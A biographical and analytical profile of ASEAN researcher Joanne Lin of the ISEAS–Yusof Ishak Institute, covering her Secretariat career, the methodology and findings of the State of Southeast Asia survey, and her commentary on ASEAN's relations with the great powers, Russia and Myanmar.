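# Joanne Lin, ASEAN researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute

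## Career: from the ASEAN Secretariat to the ASEAN Studies Centre

Joanne Lin researches the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the bloc to which all eleven Southeast Asian states belong. She is Senior Fellow and Coordinator of the ASEAN Studies Centre at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a public research institute in Singapore. From 2015 to 2021 she worked at the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta, where she headed the division that deals with the bloc's outside partners. She co-writes the institute's annual State of Southeast Asia survey, a poll of people in a position to inform or influence policy in the region. Her contributor page on Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site, lists 83 articles, many written with colleagues.

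### ASEAN and how it decides

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. According to the opening chapter of Chheng and Lim's *The Rise of Global South and Its Implications for Japan-ASEAN Partnership* (2026), decolonisation was recent, fear of communism was strong, and the founders wanted more economic self-reliance. The other states of the region joined over the following decades, with Timor-Leste joining last, in October 2025.

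ASEAN has no parliament that can make law for its members, and its staff cannot give them orders. Governments decide by consensus. A proposal goes ahead when no member objects strongly enough to stop it, so a single government can hold up the other ten. Ng Chee Khern argues in *What ASEAN can and cannot do for Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the founders made the bloc loose on purpose. Ng thinks this is one reason ASEAN has lasted, and also why it gets less done than many people would like. Lin takes much the same position in her chapter of Chheng and Lim. She writes that consensus has helped to keep the members together but can slow them down, and that they do not agree on how much of a threat China or the United States poses.

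ASEAN's members take turns as chair, and Singapore's turn comes in 2027, the bloc's sixtieth year. The debate over consensus now extends to Singapore's term. *Singapore's job as ASEAN chair*, a Lowy Institute commentary from October 2026, proposes that Singapore use the year to secure a rule on who may act when the members cannot agree in time.

ASEAN divides its work into three Communities. The Political-Security Community covers diplomacy, security and external relations, the Economic Community covers trade and market integration, and the Socio-Cultural Community covers health, education, the environment, disaster relief and much else. The Secretariat is organised the same way, with one department for political and security matters and another for economic ones, and ASEAN has a deputy secretary-general for the Socio-Cultural Community.

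ASEAN describes the Secretariat as a coordinating body that helps the bloc's committees and councils reach decisions. Each member state appoints a Permanent Representative to deal with it. Secretariat officials in Jakarta prepare meetings, draft papers and follow up on what ministers have agreed, but the member governments make the decisions.

### The Secretariat years

Little is on record about Lin's career before she joined the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta in 2015. The fullest biography, in ISEAS's *38th ASEAN Roundtable* (2023), lists more than 15 years of experience in the Singapore public sector, regional and international organisations, think tanks and NGOs. A more recent one, MIT Center for International Studies' *Joanne Lin*, gives the total as more than 20 years. Based on the later figure, she had probably been working for at least nine years when she joined the Secretariat. Neither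 biography names a ministry, agency or NGO from that period, and none of the profiles published by ISEAS, MIT and her other hosts mentions her education.

At the Secretariat, Lin was Assistant Director and Head of the External Relations Division, part of the ASEAN Political-Security Community Department. The biographies do not say when she was promoted to that post, so it is unclear how many of the six years she spent leading the division.

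Much of ASEAN's work is external relations. The bloc gives outside states and organisations a formal status that brings regular meetings, joint statements and cooperation projects. Dialogue Partners such as China, the United States, Japan and the European Union have the broadest access. Sectoral Dialogue Partners work with ASEAN in fewer fields, and Development Partners work mainly on development projects. ASEAN can also raise a relationship to a Strategic Partnership or, above that, a Comprehensive Strategic Partnership.

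Japan's case illustrates how such a relationship grows. It began in 1973 with a forum on synthetic rubber, a contentious subject for Southeast Asian countries that sold natural rubber to Japan. The first summit followed in 1977, and foreign ministers' meetings began in 1978. The two sides declared a Strategic Partnership in 2005 and raised it to a Comprehensive Strategic Partnership in September 2023. In *Japan, the Courteous Power, Bares Some Teeth for Regional Stability*, Choong and Lin (2024) interpret the 2023 upgrade as confirmation of the region's trust in Tokyo. Each step added meetings to prepare and projects to follow up, and an external relations division has similar work for all the other partners.

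In addition to the bilateral tracks, ASEAN convenes large forums. The East Asia Summit is for leaders, the ASEAN Regional Forum deals with security, and the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus brings together defence ministers from the region and partner countries.

Lin has since made this machinery a subject of research. *Managing Multipolarity* (2026), her 20-page paper for ISEAS, traces how the partnership system grew gradually from a handful of relationships into its present grades. The grades once distinguished partners by their strategic weight, access and contributions. Lin argues that the labels lost meaning as ASEAN promoted more and more partners, and that a partnership's worth now depends on what the two sides do together. She sees the system under strain because more outsiders want to join, ASEAN has little capacity to handle them, and partners bring scattered initiatives of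 their own. She thinks the number of partners matters less than whether ASEAN can keep control of the scale and purpose of the cooperation. She expects ASEAN to consolidate its existing partnerships, admit few new Dialogue Partners, and steer more applicants towards the sectoral and development grades.

That is how the problem looks from inside the Secretariat. A passage in her chapter in Chheng and Lim also reflects an insider's view, as she turns from grand strategy to paperwork. She suggests that ASEAN and Japan simplify the approval of money from their joint funds, start projects faster, and get the sectoral bodies to coordinate better. Lin does not tie these proposals to her time in Jakarta, but few outside commentators would think to bring up a joint fund's approval procedures.

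### Singapore: the institute and the centre

Lin moved to ISEAS in November 2021. The institute opened in 1968 as the Institute of Southeast Asian Studies and later added the name of Yusof Ishak, Singapore's first president. It is a Singapore statutory board, a public body outside the ministries with its own law and governing board. Its researchers work in programmes on the region's economies, its politics and strategy, climate change, media and technology, and individual countries such as the Philippines.

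The ASEAN Studies Centre, which ISEAS set up in 2008, studies ASEAN as both an institution and a process of regional cooperation. Its staff do much besides writing research papers. Salzburg Global's *Melinda Martinus*, a profile of one of Lin's colleagues, mentions the twice-yearly magazine ASEANFocus and two annual surveys, the State of Southeast Asia and the Southeast Asia Climate Outlook.

Like Lin, several of her colleagues at the institute had worked in government or at the ASEAN Secretariat. Choi Shing Kwok, who in 2023 directed the institute and headed the centre, had been permanent secretary (the top civil servant) in two Singapore ministries. Sharon Seah, then the centre's coordinator, had spent 15 years in the foreign ministry and the National Environment Agency. Julia Tijaja, who had become an Associate Senior Fellow at ISEAS by 2023, was a director in the Secretariat's economic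 department from 2015 to 2021, the same years Lin worked at the Secretariat.

Lin's first title at the centre was Lead Researcher for political and security affairs. ISEAS used it in June 2022, in its notice of a commentary by Lin (2022) that the *South China Morning Post* had republished, and again that September for another article by Lin (2022). By 21 February 2023, when the Australian site AsiaLink republished Lin's *India and Multi-Alignment* (2023), she was Co-coordinator. ISEAS then used both titles, as in the notice of an interview from ISEAS (2023) that August. The biography that ISEAS printed for its Roundtable in October 2023 lists her in both roles since November 2021, but the institute's 2022 notices give only the first. Most likely, the biography applied her starting date to both roles, though she may have held both from the start and used only one title.

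Lin was promoted in 2024. ISEAS listed her as Associate Senior Fellow in July, and again on 2 September with her *Malaysia as 2025 Asean chair* (2024). Seven weeks later, ISEAS's *39th ASEAN Roundtable* (2024) listed her as Senior Fellow and Co-coordinator.

In these years the centre divided its work to match ASEAN's three Communities, with a specialist for each. Lin covered political and security affairs, which she had also worked on in Jakarta. In its notice for an article by Lin, Martinus and Fong (2024), ISEAS lists Melinda Martinus as lead researcher for socio-cultural affairs and Kristina Fong as lead researcher for economic affairs. Martinus came from urban planning and had researched housing and slum upgrading in Indonesian cities. Both colleagues are now titled simply Fellow (Fulcrum, *Melinda Martinus*; Fulcrum, *Kristina Fong Siew Leng*). The three have since written together on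 energy security, maritime cooperation and crisis coordination in ASEAN.

### The ASEAN Roundtable

Each year the institute holds the ASEAN Roundtable, a one-day conference in Singapore for scholars, officials and commentators, with support from the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. Lin took part in the 2023 and 2024 meetings.

The theme of the 2023 Roundtable, held on 3 October, was ASEAN's place in a fragmenting world order. Kao Kim Hourn, the Secretary-General of ASEAN, gave the keynote. Panels followed on the rivalry between China and the United States, economic integration, and possible flashpoints such as the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait. The final panel returned to consensus, and Bilahari Kausikan, a former permanent secretary of Singapore's foreign ministry, spoke on whether ASEAN could do away with its "sacred cow". Lin then had 15 minutes to sum up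 the day.

A year later, on 22 October 2024, she moderated the closing session, on how ASEAN might adapt. The organisers had written in the programme that consensus slowed the bloc's decisions and hindered a coherent response to crises, and that members acted on their own when they needed to. They added that smaller groupings competed with ASEAN for attention, among them the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and BRICS, a group of emerging powers that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. Lin's panel had three speakers. Aries Arugay, a Philippine political scientist who also works at ISEAS, discussed whether such groupings compete with ASEAN's initiatives or complement them. Roland Rajah, of the Lowy Institute in Sydney, covered geoeconomic change, and the former Thai diplomat Sihasak Phuangketkeow covered the revival of ASEAN's forums. Arugay has since become one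 of Lin's co-authors.

The programme from ISIS Malaysia (2025), a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, lists her as a speaker at a dialogue in Malaysia in September 2025. Her session was on a similar topic, how ASEAN should deal with BRICS and the G20.

### Coordinator, and a fellowship at MIT

Lin succeeded Seah as Coordinator between the middle of 2025 and the following spring. Seah still had the title on 30 June 2025 in an author profile, Pearls and Irritations' *Sharon Seah* (2025), and Lin appeared only as Senior Fellow at the Malaysian dialogue that September. The byline of Lin's chapter in Chheng and Lim, which the publication list of the MIT Center for International Studies dates to March 2026, lists her as Senior Fellow and Coordinator. Bylines often lag behind appointments, so the handover cannot be dated more precisely. Two profiles, APLN's *Joanne LIN* and the National Maritime Foundation's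 *About the Speaker*, are well out of date and still list her as Co-coordinator and Lead Researcher.

Lin took on a larger part in the survey with the post. In 2024 ISEAS described Seah as the survey's lead author. Lin is named first on the 2026 report, ahead of Martinus and Fong, and NYSEAN's *Our Events* listing shows her presenting the main findings at the online launch on 6 April 2026.

By then Lin was also affiliated with the MIT Center for International Studies in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which lists her as a Fulbright Fellow and Visiting Scholar. Fulbright is a US government exchange programme that pays for foreign scholars to spend time at American institutions. MIT's profile doesn't give the dates of her fellowship or a research project. The March 2026 chapter is the earliest dated work to mention the fellowship, and she was still a fellow on 30 May, when the center posted *Tariffs,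 war and broken trust* (2026), in which she discusses Southeast Asian frustration with President Trump's policies. She has kept her position in Singapore during the fellowship. The chapter and an undated Business Times author note, *Joanne Lin and Aries A. Arugay*, both list the two affiliations.

MIT lists her work under two names. The chapter gives her name as Joanne Lin Weiling, and the center files it under W, while the survey report is under L.

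## The State of Southeast Asia survey: how it is made and what it finds

Lin's most widely quoted work is the State of Southeast Asia survey, which the ASEAN Studies Centre has run every year since 2019. Most headlines about the survey cover one question: if ASEAN had to align itself with China or the United States, which should it choose? In 2026, 52.0% chose China and 48.0% the United States. How much this lead means depends on who answered and how the centre turned their answers into a regional figure.

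### Lin's part in the survey

Lin was still in Jakarta when the first three editions came out. Tang, Hoang and colleagues' *The State of Southeast Asia* (2020) has five authors, and Lin is not one of them. The earliest edition known to carry her name is Seah, Lin and colleagues' *The State of Southeast Asia* (2022), which lists her second of seven authors. Its fieldwork began on 11 November 2021, the month she joined the institute, so her colleagues had probably settled most of the questions before she arrived.

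Lin was again listed second, after Sharon Seah, in ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute's *The State of Southeast Asia 2024 Survey Report* (2024) and in Seah, Lin and colleagues' *The State of Southeast Asia* (2025). Her place in the 2023 report is less clear, because a listing of Seah's *The State of Southeast Asia 2023* (2023) shortens the authors to "Sharon Seah et al." Lin is listed first of six authors in Lin, Martinus and colleagues' *The State of Southeast Asia 2026 Survey Report* (2026), and Seah is no longer listed.

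Lin discussed the survey's 2025 edition on the Malaysian talk show Consider This. In 2026 she wrote three commentaries on the new figures, one of them with Melinda Martinus.

### From 2,008 answers to one average

Lin and her co-authors ran the 2026 survey entirely online, from 5 January to 20 February. It had 43 questions, not counting follow-ups, and took 20 to 35 minutes. Respondents could answer in English, Bahasa Indonesia, Burmese, Khmer, Thai, Vietnamese or, for the first time, Tetum, one of Timor-Leste's official languages. Unlike the 2022 edition, the 2026 survey had no Lao version.

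To take part, people had to meet criteria on nationality, education, affiliation and age. The team then screened them on their knowledge of ASEAN and their interest in current affairs. This is purposive sampling, in which researchers select people who fit a description instead of drawing names at random from a population. Some but not all respondents came through panel providers, companies that keep lists of people willing to take surveys. Lin and colleagues do not state how many did. After the survey, the team removed duplicate responses and those from people who had rushed or given the same answer throughout.

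Of the 2,008 people who completed the survey in 2026, 42.9% worked in the private sector and 21.1% in government. Another 19.5% came from universities, think tanks and research institutes, 11.2% from civil society, NGOs and the media, and 5.3% from regional or international organisations. About two in five were 35 or younger, and one in ten had no university degree. Journalists often call the respondents elites, which slightly overstates their standing.

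The mix of respondents has also changed a great deal. In 2022 government officials were the largest group, at 38.5%, and business people made up only 11.1%. Results could have shifted between those years because opinions changed or because the respondents were different. Readers cannot tell which, because the published tables break the answers down by country but not by profession.

The centre works out the percentages within each country and then averages the eleven countries, so each counts for one eleventh of the regional figure, or about 9.1%. In 2026 Singapore had 246 respondents and Timor-Leste had 67, so one Timorese answer counted as much as about 3.7 Singaporean answers. If the centre had pooled all the respondents instead, Singapore would have made up 12.3% of the regional result and Timor-Leste 3.3%.

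The State of Southeast Asia survey gives each of the eleven countries equal weight in its average, citing ASEAN's practice of giving members an equal say whatever their size. The average therefore does not reflect differences in their populations.

The centre began weighting each country equally in 2022, and the 2020 results show how this can affect the findings. The 2020 edition pooled its 1,308 respondents, and 53.6% of them chose the United States over China, according to Radio Free Asia's *SE Asia Survey Shows Narrow Preference for United States amid US-China Rivalry*. But Deogracias (2020), writing for the Philippine site Vera Files, counted majorities for China in seven of the ten countries. When the countries are weighted equally, as in Lee and Choong's *Southeast Asian Perceptions of China* (2024), the US lead that year shrinks to 50.2% against 49.8%.

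### China 52, the United States 48

The centre first asked respondents the forced-choice question in the 2020 edition. The table gives the results with each country weighted equally. Figures up to 2024 come from Lee and Choong, and later ones come from the 2026 report. Older news stories may give different figures. Mothership (2021), for example, reported the 2021 result as first published, with 61.5% for the United States.

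| Edition | China | United States | Countries in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 10 |
| 2021 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 10 |
| 2022 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 10 |
| 2023 | 38.9% | 61.1% | 10 |
| 2024 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 10 |
| 2025 | 47.7% | 52.3% | 10 |
| 2026 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 11 |

The 2026 respondents were not a random sample. Nobody knows what chance any given official or executive had of being included, so no margin of error strictly applies. Even in a random sample, unequal weights would reduce the information in the 2,008 answers to that of about 1,790 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula. The 95% margin of error would then be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,790), or about 2.3 percentage points. China's share could lie anywhere between 49.7% and 54.3%, which leaves room for a very narrow US lead, and the real uncertainty may well be larger.

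A small part of China's gain since 2025 comes from adding Timor-Leste to the average. The centre polled Timorese respondents in 2025 but left them out of the average until the country joined ASEAN. In 2026, 58.2% of Timorese respondents chose China. Without them, China's share would be 51.4%.

The rest of the gain came from four countries. China's share rose by 19.2 points in Singapore, 14.3 in Vietnam, 9.6 in the Philippines and 7.9 in Indonesia. In the other six older members, it fell by 0.6 to 4.0 points. If Singapore's answers had not changed since 2025, the eleven-country average would have been 50.3% for China, nearly a tie. Laos was also nearly tied, with percentages that work out to 78 people for the United States and 77 for China.

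The swing in 2024 was much larger, and its cause was more visible. In Indonesia, Malaysia and Brunei, which all have Muslim majorities, China's share jumped by 15 to 20 points in a year. Lee and Choong, Lin's colleagues at ISEAS, think the war in Gaza probably turned respondents there against the United States. They also argue that people wanted to keep the peace with a power they feared, and that the result did not show affection for China. Half of all respondents that year had little or no confidence that China would "do the right thing" for the world.

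In a separate 2026 question about how ASEAN should respond to the rivalry, only 6.3% of respondents said it has to pick a side. Another 55.2% wanted it to become more resilient and united, and 24.1% wanted it to continue siding with neither.

### Climate, Trump and trust

Respondents picked three challenges facing the region from a list of eight. Climate change and extreme weather came first, chosen by 60.0%, up from 55.3% in 2025. Economic tension between major powers followed with 51.7%, and domestic political instability with 46.1%.

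In another question, on geopolitical events, US leadership under President Trump ranked first with 51.9%, just ahead of global scam operations with 51.4%. Aggressive behaviour in the South China Sea, which ranked first the year before, received 48.2%, and the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand received 40.5%.

The question was about the top concerns of the respondent's *government*, and each person could choose three. The report's highlights nonetheless describe Trump's leadership as the "top geopolitical concern" of more than half of respondents, and Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Trump Tops List of Geopolitical Concerns in Southeast Asia* repeats the description. Only half a point separates the first two items, so their order could easily change. The regional average also hides large differences between countries. In the Philippines, 87.7% chose the South China Sea, compared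 with 15.8% in Thailand, where 88.9% chose the border conflict.

The survey also reflects the slowness that comes with consensus. The most common worry about ASEAN, chosen by 34.7% of respondents, is that it is slow and ineffective and is becoming irrelevant. A similar answer drew 70.1% in 2022, but respondents could pick three worries then and only one now, so the lower figure does not mean people have become more satisfied.

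The trust questions measure how confident respondents are that a power will "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance. The figures below combine "confident" with "very confident", and "little confidence" with "no confidence". The remaining respondents chose "no comment".

| | Trust 2025 | Trust 2026 | Distrust 2025 | Distrust 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 66.8% | 65.6% | 16.5% | 15.7% |
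| European Union | 51.9% | 55.9% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| United States | 47.2% | 44.0% | 33.0% | 35.5% |
| China | 36.6% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| India | 35.3% | 38.5% | 35.8% | 34.1% |

Respondents still trusted the United States slightly more than China, though a narrow majority picked China in the forced choice. The gap is closing faster than the table shows, because Timorese respondents, who were added to the average in 2026, trust the United States more than respondents from any other member do. Among the ten older members, the United States' lead shrank within a year from more than ten points to less than two, as trust in it fell from 47.2% to 42.1% and trust in China rose from 36.6% to 40.4%.

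None of the 43 questions is about AI. The one on digital policy concerns the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a planned set of common rules for digital trade. In 2026, 44.8% of respondents expected it to contribute significantly to digital skills and trade, up from 37.3%. The share also rose, from 17.4% to 21.0%, for those who expected only a limited effect because standards and capabilities differ so much between countries.

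### Balance, or a tilt towards Beijing?

Lin sums up the 2026 results by saying that the region "still wants balance, not alignment", as quoted in the MIT Center for International Studies' *China returns as Southeast Asia’s preferred superpower as fears grow*. She adds that balance is becoming harder to keep. In Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, she writes that the region is uneasy about both China and the United States, for different reasons. It sees China's power as permanent and wants Beijing to show restraint. It finds Washington unpredictable on trade and doubts its commitment to international rules.

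In her second commentary, *When US leadership loses its sheen* (2026), Lin argues that the foundations of US influence are "gradually narrowing" to security. Only 14.8% of respondents now have the most confidence in the United States to champion free trade, placing it behind ASEAN, China and the EU. ASEAN also moved ahead of it for the first time on upholding international law, by 23.4% to 22.3%. But 42.7% are still confident in the United States as a strategic partner and provider of regional security, while 32.3% have little or no confidence. Lin warns against reading the 52 to 48 result as a pivot to Beijing.

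The figures mostly support her argument. The fall in trust among the ten older members supports her case about Washington more strongly than the averages she uses. Her case about China is less complete. The Fulcrum commentary stresses the region's worries about Chinese power, but neither piece mentions that trust in China rose, or that it exceeded distrust for the first time, although the report she led covers both. Trust in China was only 24.8% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2026, so fear alone explains support for China less well than it did two years earlier.

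Others drew firmer conclusions. Malay Mail (2026), citing The Straits Times, called China the "favored superpower" of ASEAN respondents, though it also reported that most of them put strategic autonomy first. Yang's *Southeast Asian economies lean toward Beijing* (2026), in *China Daily*, stated the shift in its headline. That headline is hard to reconcile with the country tables, where the United States came out ahead in five of eleven members. Such verdicts have also been short-lived so far. A year earlier, Lin Suling's *US reclaims spot as Southeast Asia’s preferred superpower* (2025), in The Straits Times, had reported a "pendulum swing" the other way.

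In *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China*, Joshua Kurlantzick of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found evidence of weak US influence "even among allies and partners". He linked this to Trump's foreign policy and argued that the war with Iran had done further damage. The survey supports part of his argument. Respondents in Thailand, a treaty ally, chose China over the United States by 55.0% to 45.0%, and those in Singapore, a close partner, did so by 66.3% to 33.7%. But respondents in the Philippines, also an ally, chose the United States by more than three to one. The questionnaire had no question on a war with Iran, so his claim about the war rests on other evidence.

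Du Lan, of the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, also treats the result as a warning to Washington. In *Southeast Asia Seeks Stability Amid Uncertainty* (2026), Du blames a "confrontational" US policy and says US influence will probably decline further unless that policy changes. Lin would agree that US influence is declining. But respondents also worried about China. Of those who named it as the region's strongest political and strategic power, 66.1% were worried about its growing influence, while 56.8% of those who named the United States were worried about growing US influence.

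### Timing, wording and very small groups

Lin and colleagues offer the survey as a snapshot of attitudes and write that it is "not meant to present a definitive view" of regional issues. They advise reading the regional averages alongside the country results.

The survey's results can be out of date by the time they are published. The Diplomat's *The Latest ‘State of Southeast Asia’ Survey is a Time Capsule* (2025) criticised the 2025 edition because its fieldwork had ended on 15 February, weeks before Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April. The report came out the next day, when its finding that 19% saw the United States as the leading champion of free trade already looked outdated. The 2026 edition had a similar gap, with publication on 7 April, almost seven weeks after the last answers.

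The Diplomat also found some of the answer options clumsy. The 2025 list of ways for the United States to improve relations included making trade "truly mutually beneficial by addressing trade imbalances". The article pointed out that Trump's tariffs could fit that description. The 2026 survey replaced the option with one about pursuing free trade and strategic partnerships instead of punitive tariffs. The new wording is clearer, but responses to it can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

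The follow-up questions pose a less visible problem because they go only to people who gave a particular earlier answer. Lin's commentary on US standing emphasizes that 43.4% chose sanctions and tariffs as what could most damage a positive view of the United States, but only the 658 people who expected relations with Washington to improve had answered that question. The advice to respect international law, at 38.5%, came from the 601 who expected relations to get worse. Lin presents both figures as the views of respondents in general. The tariff figure had still doubled from 21.3%, a rise too large to dismiss.

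Equal weighting makes results from small groups like these less reliable, because each country keeps its one-eleventh share of the regional average however few of its respondents are asked a question. One question, on how China could improve relations, went only to those who expected relations with China to worsen. That was 116 people in the Philippines and two in Timor-Leste, and the two groups counted equally in the regional average. One of the two Timor-Leste respondents chose peaceful settlement of territorial disputes. The report gives this as 50.0% and treats it as a sign of how much Timor-Leste cares about international law.

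## Lin's writing on ASEAN, from great-power rivalry to digital cooperation

Most of Lin's commentary consists of short Fulcrum articles, many timed to a summit or a ministers' meeting. She usually writes with others. Of the five newest articles on her Fulcrum page in early December 2026, only the one on Russia is hers alone. Some of her Fulcrum articles belong to ASEANFocus+, a series of quick analyses from the ASEAN Studies Centre. Other outlets republish some of her articles. The Business Times in Singapore ran one on President Trump's visit to Manila, and the Euro-Burma Office reposted Lin and Martinus (2025), *The Thailand-Cambodia Border Crisis is ASEAN's Moment of Truth*.

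Lin has written with many co-authors, so it is hard to tell who contributed which argument. The arguments that recur with different co-authors are the safest to attribute to her. The most frequent is that ASEAN is good at bringing governments together but much weaker at getting things done afterwards.

### Room between the great powers

Lin also defends ASEAN's freedom to choose its own partners, even Russia. On 17 and 18 June 2026, nine of the eleven members sent their heads of state or government to meet Vladimir Putin in Kazan, Russia, while Indonesia and Myanmar sent lower-ranking representatives. In Fulcrum's *Russia's Place at ASEAN's Table*, Lin denies that this was a tilt towards Moscow. She argues that US policy had become hard to predict and trade and energy supplies were under strain, so it made little sense for the region to shut out any partner, even a secondary one. ASEAN's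 central place in regional diplomacy also depends partly on its ability to host every major power, including unsavoury ones.

She uses Singapore to show how a government can keep talking to Russia without giving up its principles. Singapore imposed sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's trip to Kazan was the first by a Singapore leader since then. Lin sees no contradiction, because the sanctions covered specific financial, military and technological activities linked to the war and were never meant to end diplomatic relations.

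Lin does not expect much from the partnership. She writes that Russia needs ASEAN more than ASEAN needs Russia, and that sanctions complicate banking, insurance and shipping for even promising deals. She thinks the useful results will mostly be bilateral, such as Vietnam's nuclear cooperation with Moscow. Putin, however, gains pictures of a warm welcome. Lin sees a risk to ASEAN's reputation, because the invasion clearly breached the principles of the bloc's own Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, a 1976 pact on sovereignty and the peaceful settlement of disputes.

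Lin argues that ASEAN can engage Russia without endorsing its war, provided that its language and its next actions make the difference clear. But she also reports that the leaders at Kazan emphasised practical cooperation over the conflict, which was a poor start by her own test.

Lin's tone on the United States has varied with the occasion and the co-author. Before Trump attended the Kuala Lumpur summit in October 2025, Lin and Choong (2025) wrote in *MAGA Show on ASEAN's Stage* that they expected him to insist on his tariffs, ask for more money for US protection and offer no new economic initiative. Lin was more hopeful in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's visit puts Asean's convening power to the test* (2025), expecting some "political theatre" but also a rare chance for the region's leaders to discuss tariffs and supply chains with him directly.

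Lin, Martinus and Fong (2025) were warmer still after the summit. In *47th ASEAN Summit*, they took Trump's presence as a sign that Washington remained invested in ASEAN's meetings, though it still preferred to deal with countries one at a time. They counted the peace accord between Thailand and Cambodia, which Trump had helped to broker, among the summit's tangible outcomes. Fighting on the border resumed that December, and Lin and Arugay (2026), in *Trump returns to Manila*, cite the clashes as proof of how fragile the accord was.

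Lin and Arugay published that article on 16 November 2026, as Trump returned to the Philippines for the 49th ASEAN Summit and its related meetings. They welcomed the visit but asked whether it would produce real cooperation or more bilateral deals and showmanship. They also thought Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping soon afterwards, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in China, might overshadow the visit. They warned that US standing in the region would continue to suffer if Washington kept putting bilateral interests ahead of ASEAN's own forums.

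Trump did attend the summit, on 17 and 18 November, according to *ASEAN Outcomes and Trump's Manila Visit* (Sato, 2026), written for the US think tank CSIS. Before the visit, Chinese Premier Li Qiang urged China and ASEAN to stay united and ward off interference, according to *Chinese premier lauds 'extraordinary' ties with ASEAN ahead of Trump visit* (Interaksyon, 2026). Trump's attendance addresses the old complaint that US presidents skip these meetings. But Lin and Arugay asked what would follow, and it is too early to answer that less than three weeks after the summit.

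### Convening and delivering

When the Philippines became ASEAN's chair on 1 January 2026, members had high hopes that it would steer the bloc through an uncertain year, Lin and Arugay wrote in *Navigating Our Future Together?*. By May, the war in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies and threatened trade. In *ASEAN's Collective Resilience Agenda*, Lin, Fong and Martinus (2026) argued that the crisis had exposed the region's vulnerability but had also brought members' policies unusually close together. At their summit in Cebu that month, the leaders issued a joint statement on the crisis and renewed their attention to energy, food, trade and maritime cooperation. Lin and her co-authors saw an opportunity in this and wanted ASEAN to build on it before the next shock.

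The foreign ministers met near Manila from 20 to 24 July. Three days later, Huynh, Lin and Fong published *ASEAN's Convening Power Meets Its Delivery Test*. They found no breakthrough but plenty of evidence that ASEAN could still bring major powers together. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, held long talks with his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, even though the US had just condemned China's conduct in the South China Sea. Rubio also met Russia's Sergey Lavrov in person for the first time in a year. The Quad's foreign ministers met alongside ASEAN's gatherings for the first time.

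ASEAN also admitted Türkiye as its twelfth Dialogue Partner and made Germany and Qatar Sectoral Dialogue Partners. This matches Lin's expectation in *Managing Multipolarity* that few newcomers will join at the top level and more will join below it. Sweden, Poland, Romania and Lithuania joined the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, and ASEAN issued guidelines for working with treaty members that are not formal partners.

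Huynh and colleagues like the guidelines because they let ASEAN test a country's commitment before considering a closer relationship. They add that this could keep out states whose agendas might disrupt summits, and name Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Ukraine. Ukraine's inclusion is awkward to read alongside Lin's article on Kazan, since Russia, which invaded Ukraine, is already a Dialogue Partner. Lin does not discuss this contrast in either article.

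Chinese and Philippine vessels clashed at Second Thomas Shoal the day before the ministers' meeting opened, and a standoff at Scarborough Shoal followed the day after Wang met ASEAN's ministers. Huynh and colleagues concluded from the timing that ASEAN could host the great powers without changing what they did at sea.

The obstacles to energy cooperation lie within ASEAN. The members have revised an agreement on sharing information and helping one another in an oil shortage, after the first version achieved little. Each government must ratify the new text before anyone benefits. The planned ASEAN Power Grid has made progress among small groups of neighbours, such as Laos, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. A region-wide grid still needs financing and compatible regulations.

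The East Asia Summit shows the same problem more clearly. In October 2025, Malaysia got all 18 members to attend, but they could not agree on a joint statement. Lin and colleagues wrote that people increasingly viewed the summit as peripheral, and several countries sent someone more junior to it even though their leaders had come to Kuala Lumpur.

Other commentators judge ASEAN differently. In *ASEAN centrality on display in Manila* (2026), Gurjit Singh took the July meetings as proof that ASEAN is still the main convening platform of the Indo-Pacific. Lin would accept that and ask what the platform is for. Simone Galimberti's much harsher *ASEAN Summit* (2026), published a week before the leaders met in November, describes an institutional facade that can no longer hide ASEAN's failure to govern a region in crisis. That is a demanding standard, because ASEAN's members never gave it the power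 to govern. Lin expects only that governments carry out what they have already agreed. At least one government shares this view, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia urges ASEAN to deliver promises as Middle East crisis looms* (2026), which reported that Indonesia told the July meeting ASEAN had to match its commitments with tangible results.

Lin and her co-authors are better at identifying what is missing than at explaining how to get it. Ratification, money and common regulations all depend on national governments, but they do not say what ASEAN should do when a government stalls. The Lowy Institute commentary on Singapore's turn as chair at least proposes a rule for such cases.

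### Myanmar: progress first

Myanmar's military seized power in 2021. ASEAN responded with the Five-Point Consensus, which calls for an end to violence, dialogue among all parties, humanitarian aid, and a special envoy who can visit the country and mediate. ASEAN also stopped inviting Myanmar's political leaders to its summits, and a senior civil servant represented the country at the Cebu summit in May 2026.

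After military-run elections in Myanmar in December 2025 and January 2026, a parliament full of loyalists made the coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, president in April. His government wants Myanmar's full place in ASEAN restored. In *ASEAN must hold the line on Five-Point Consensus for Myanmar's reintegration*, a commentary for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, Lin (2026) argues that ASEAN should readmit Myanmar only after demonstrable progress, not in the hope that progress will follow.

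ASEAN's official position is close to hers. In July the foreign ministers asked for concrete and measurable steps, including a permanent end to violence, the release of all political prisoners and safe access for aid, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *59th ASEAN Foreign Ministers' Meeting and Related Meetings in Manila* (2026). But their communiqué took note of the elections and left room for re-engagement. Huynh and colleagues judged that the ministers did not mean this as recognition, and worried more that individual governments' separate contacts with the new administration could make it seem normal without any progress in return.

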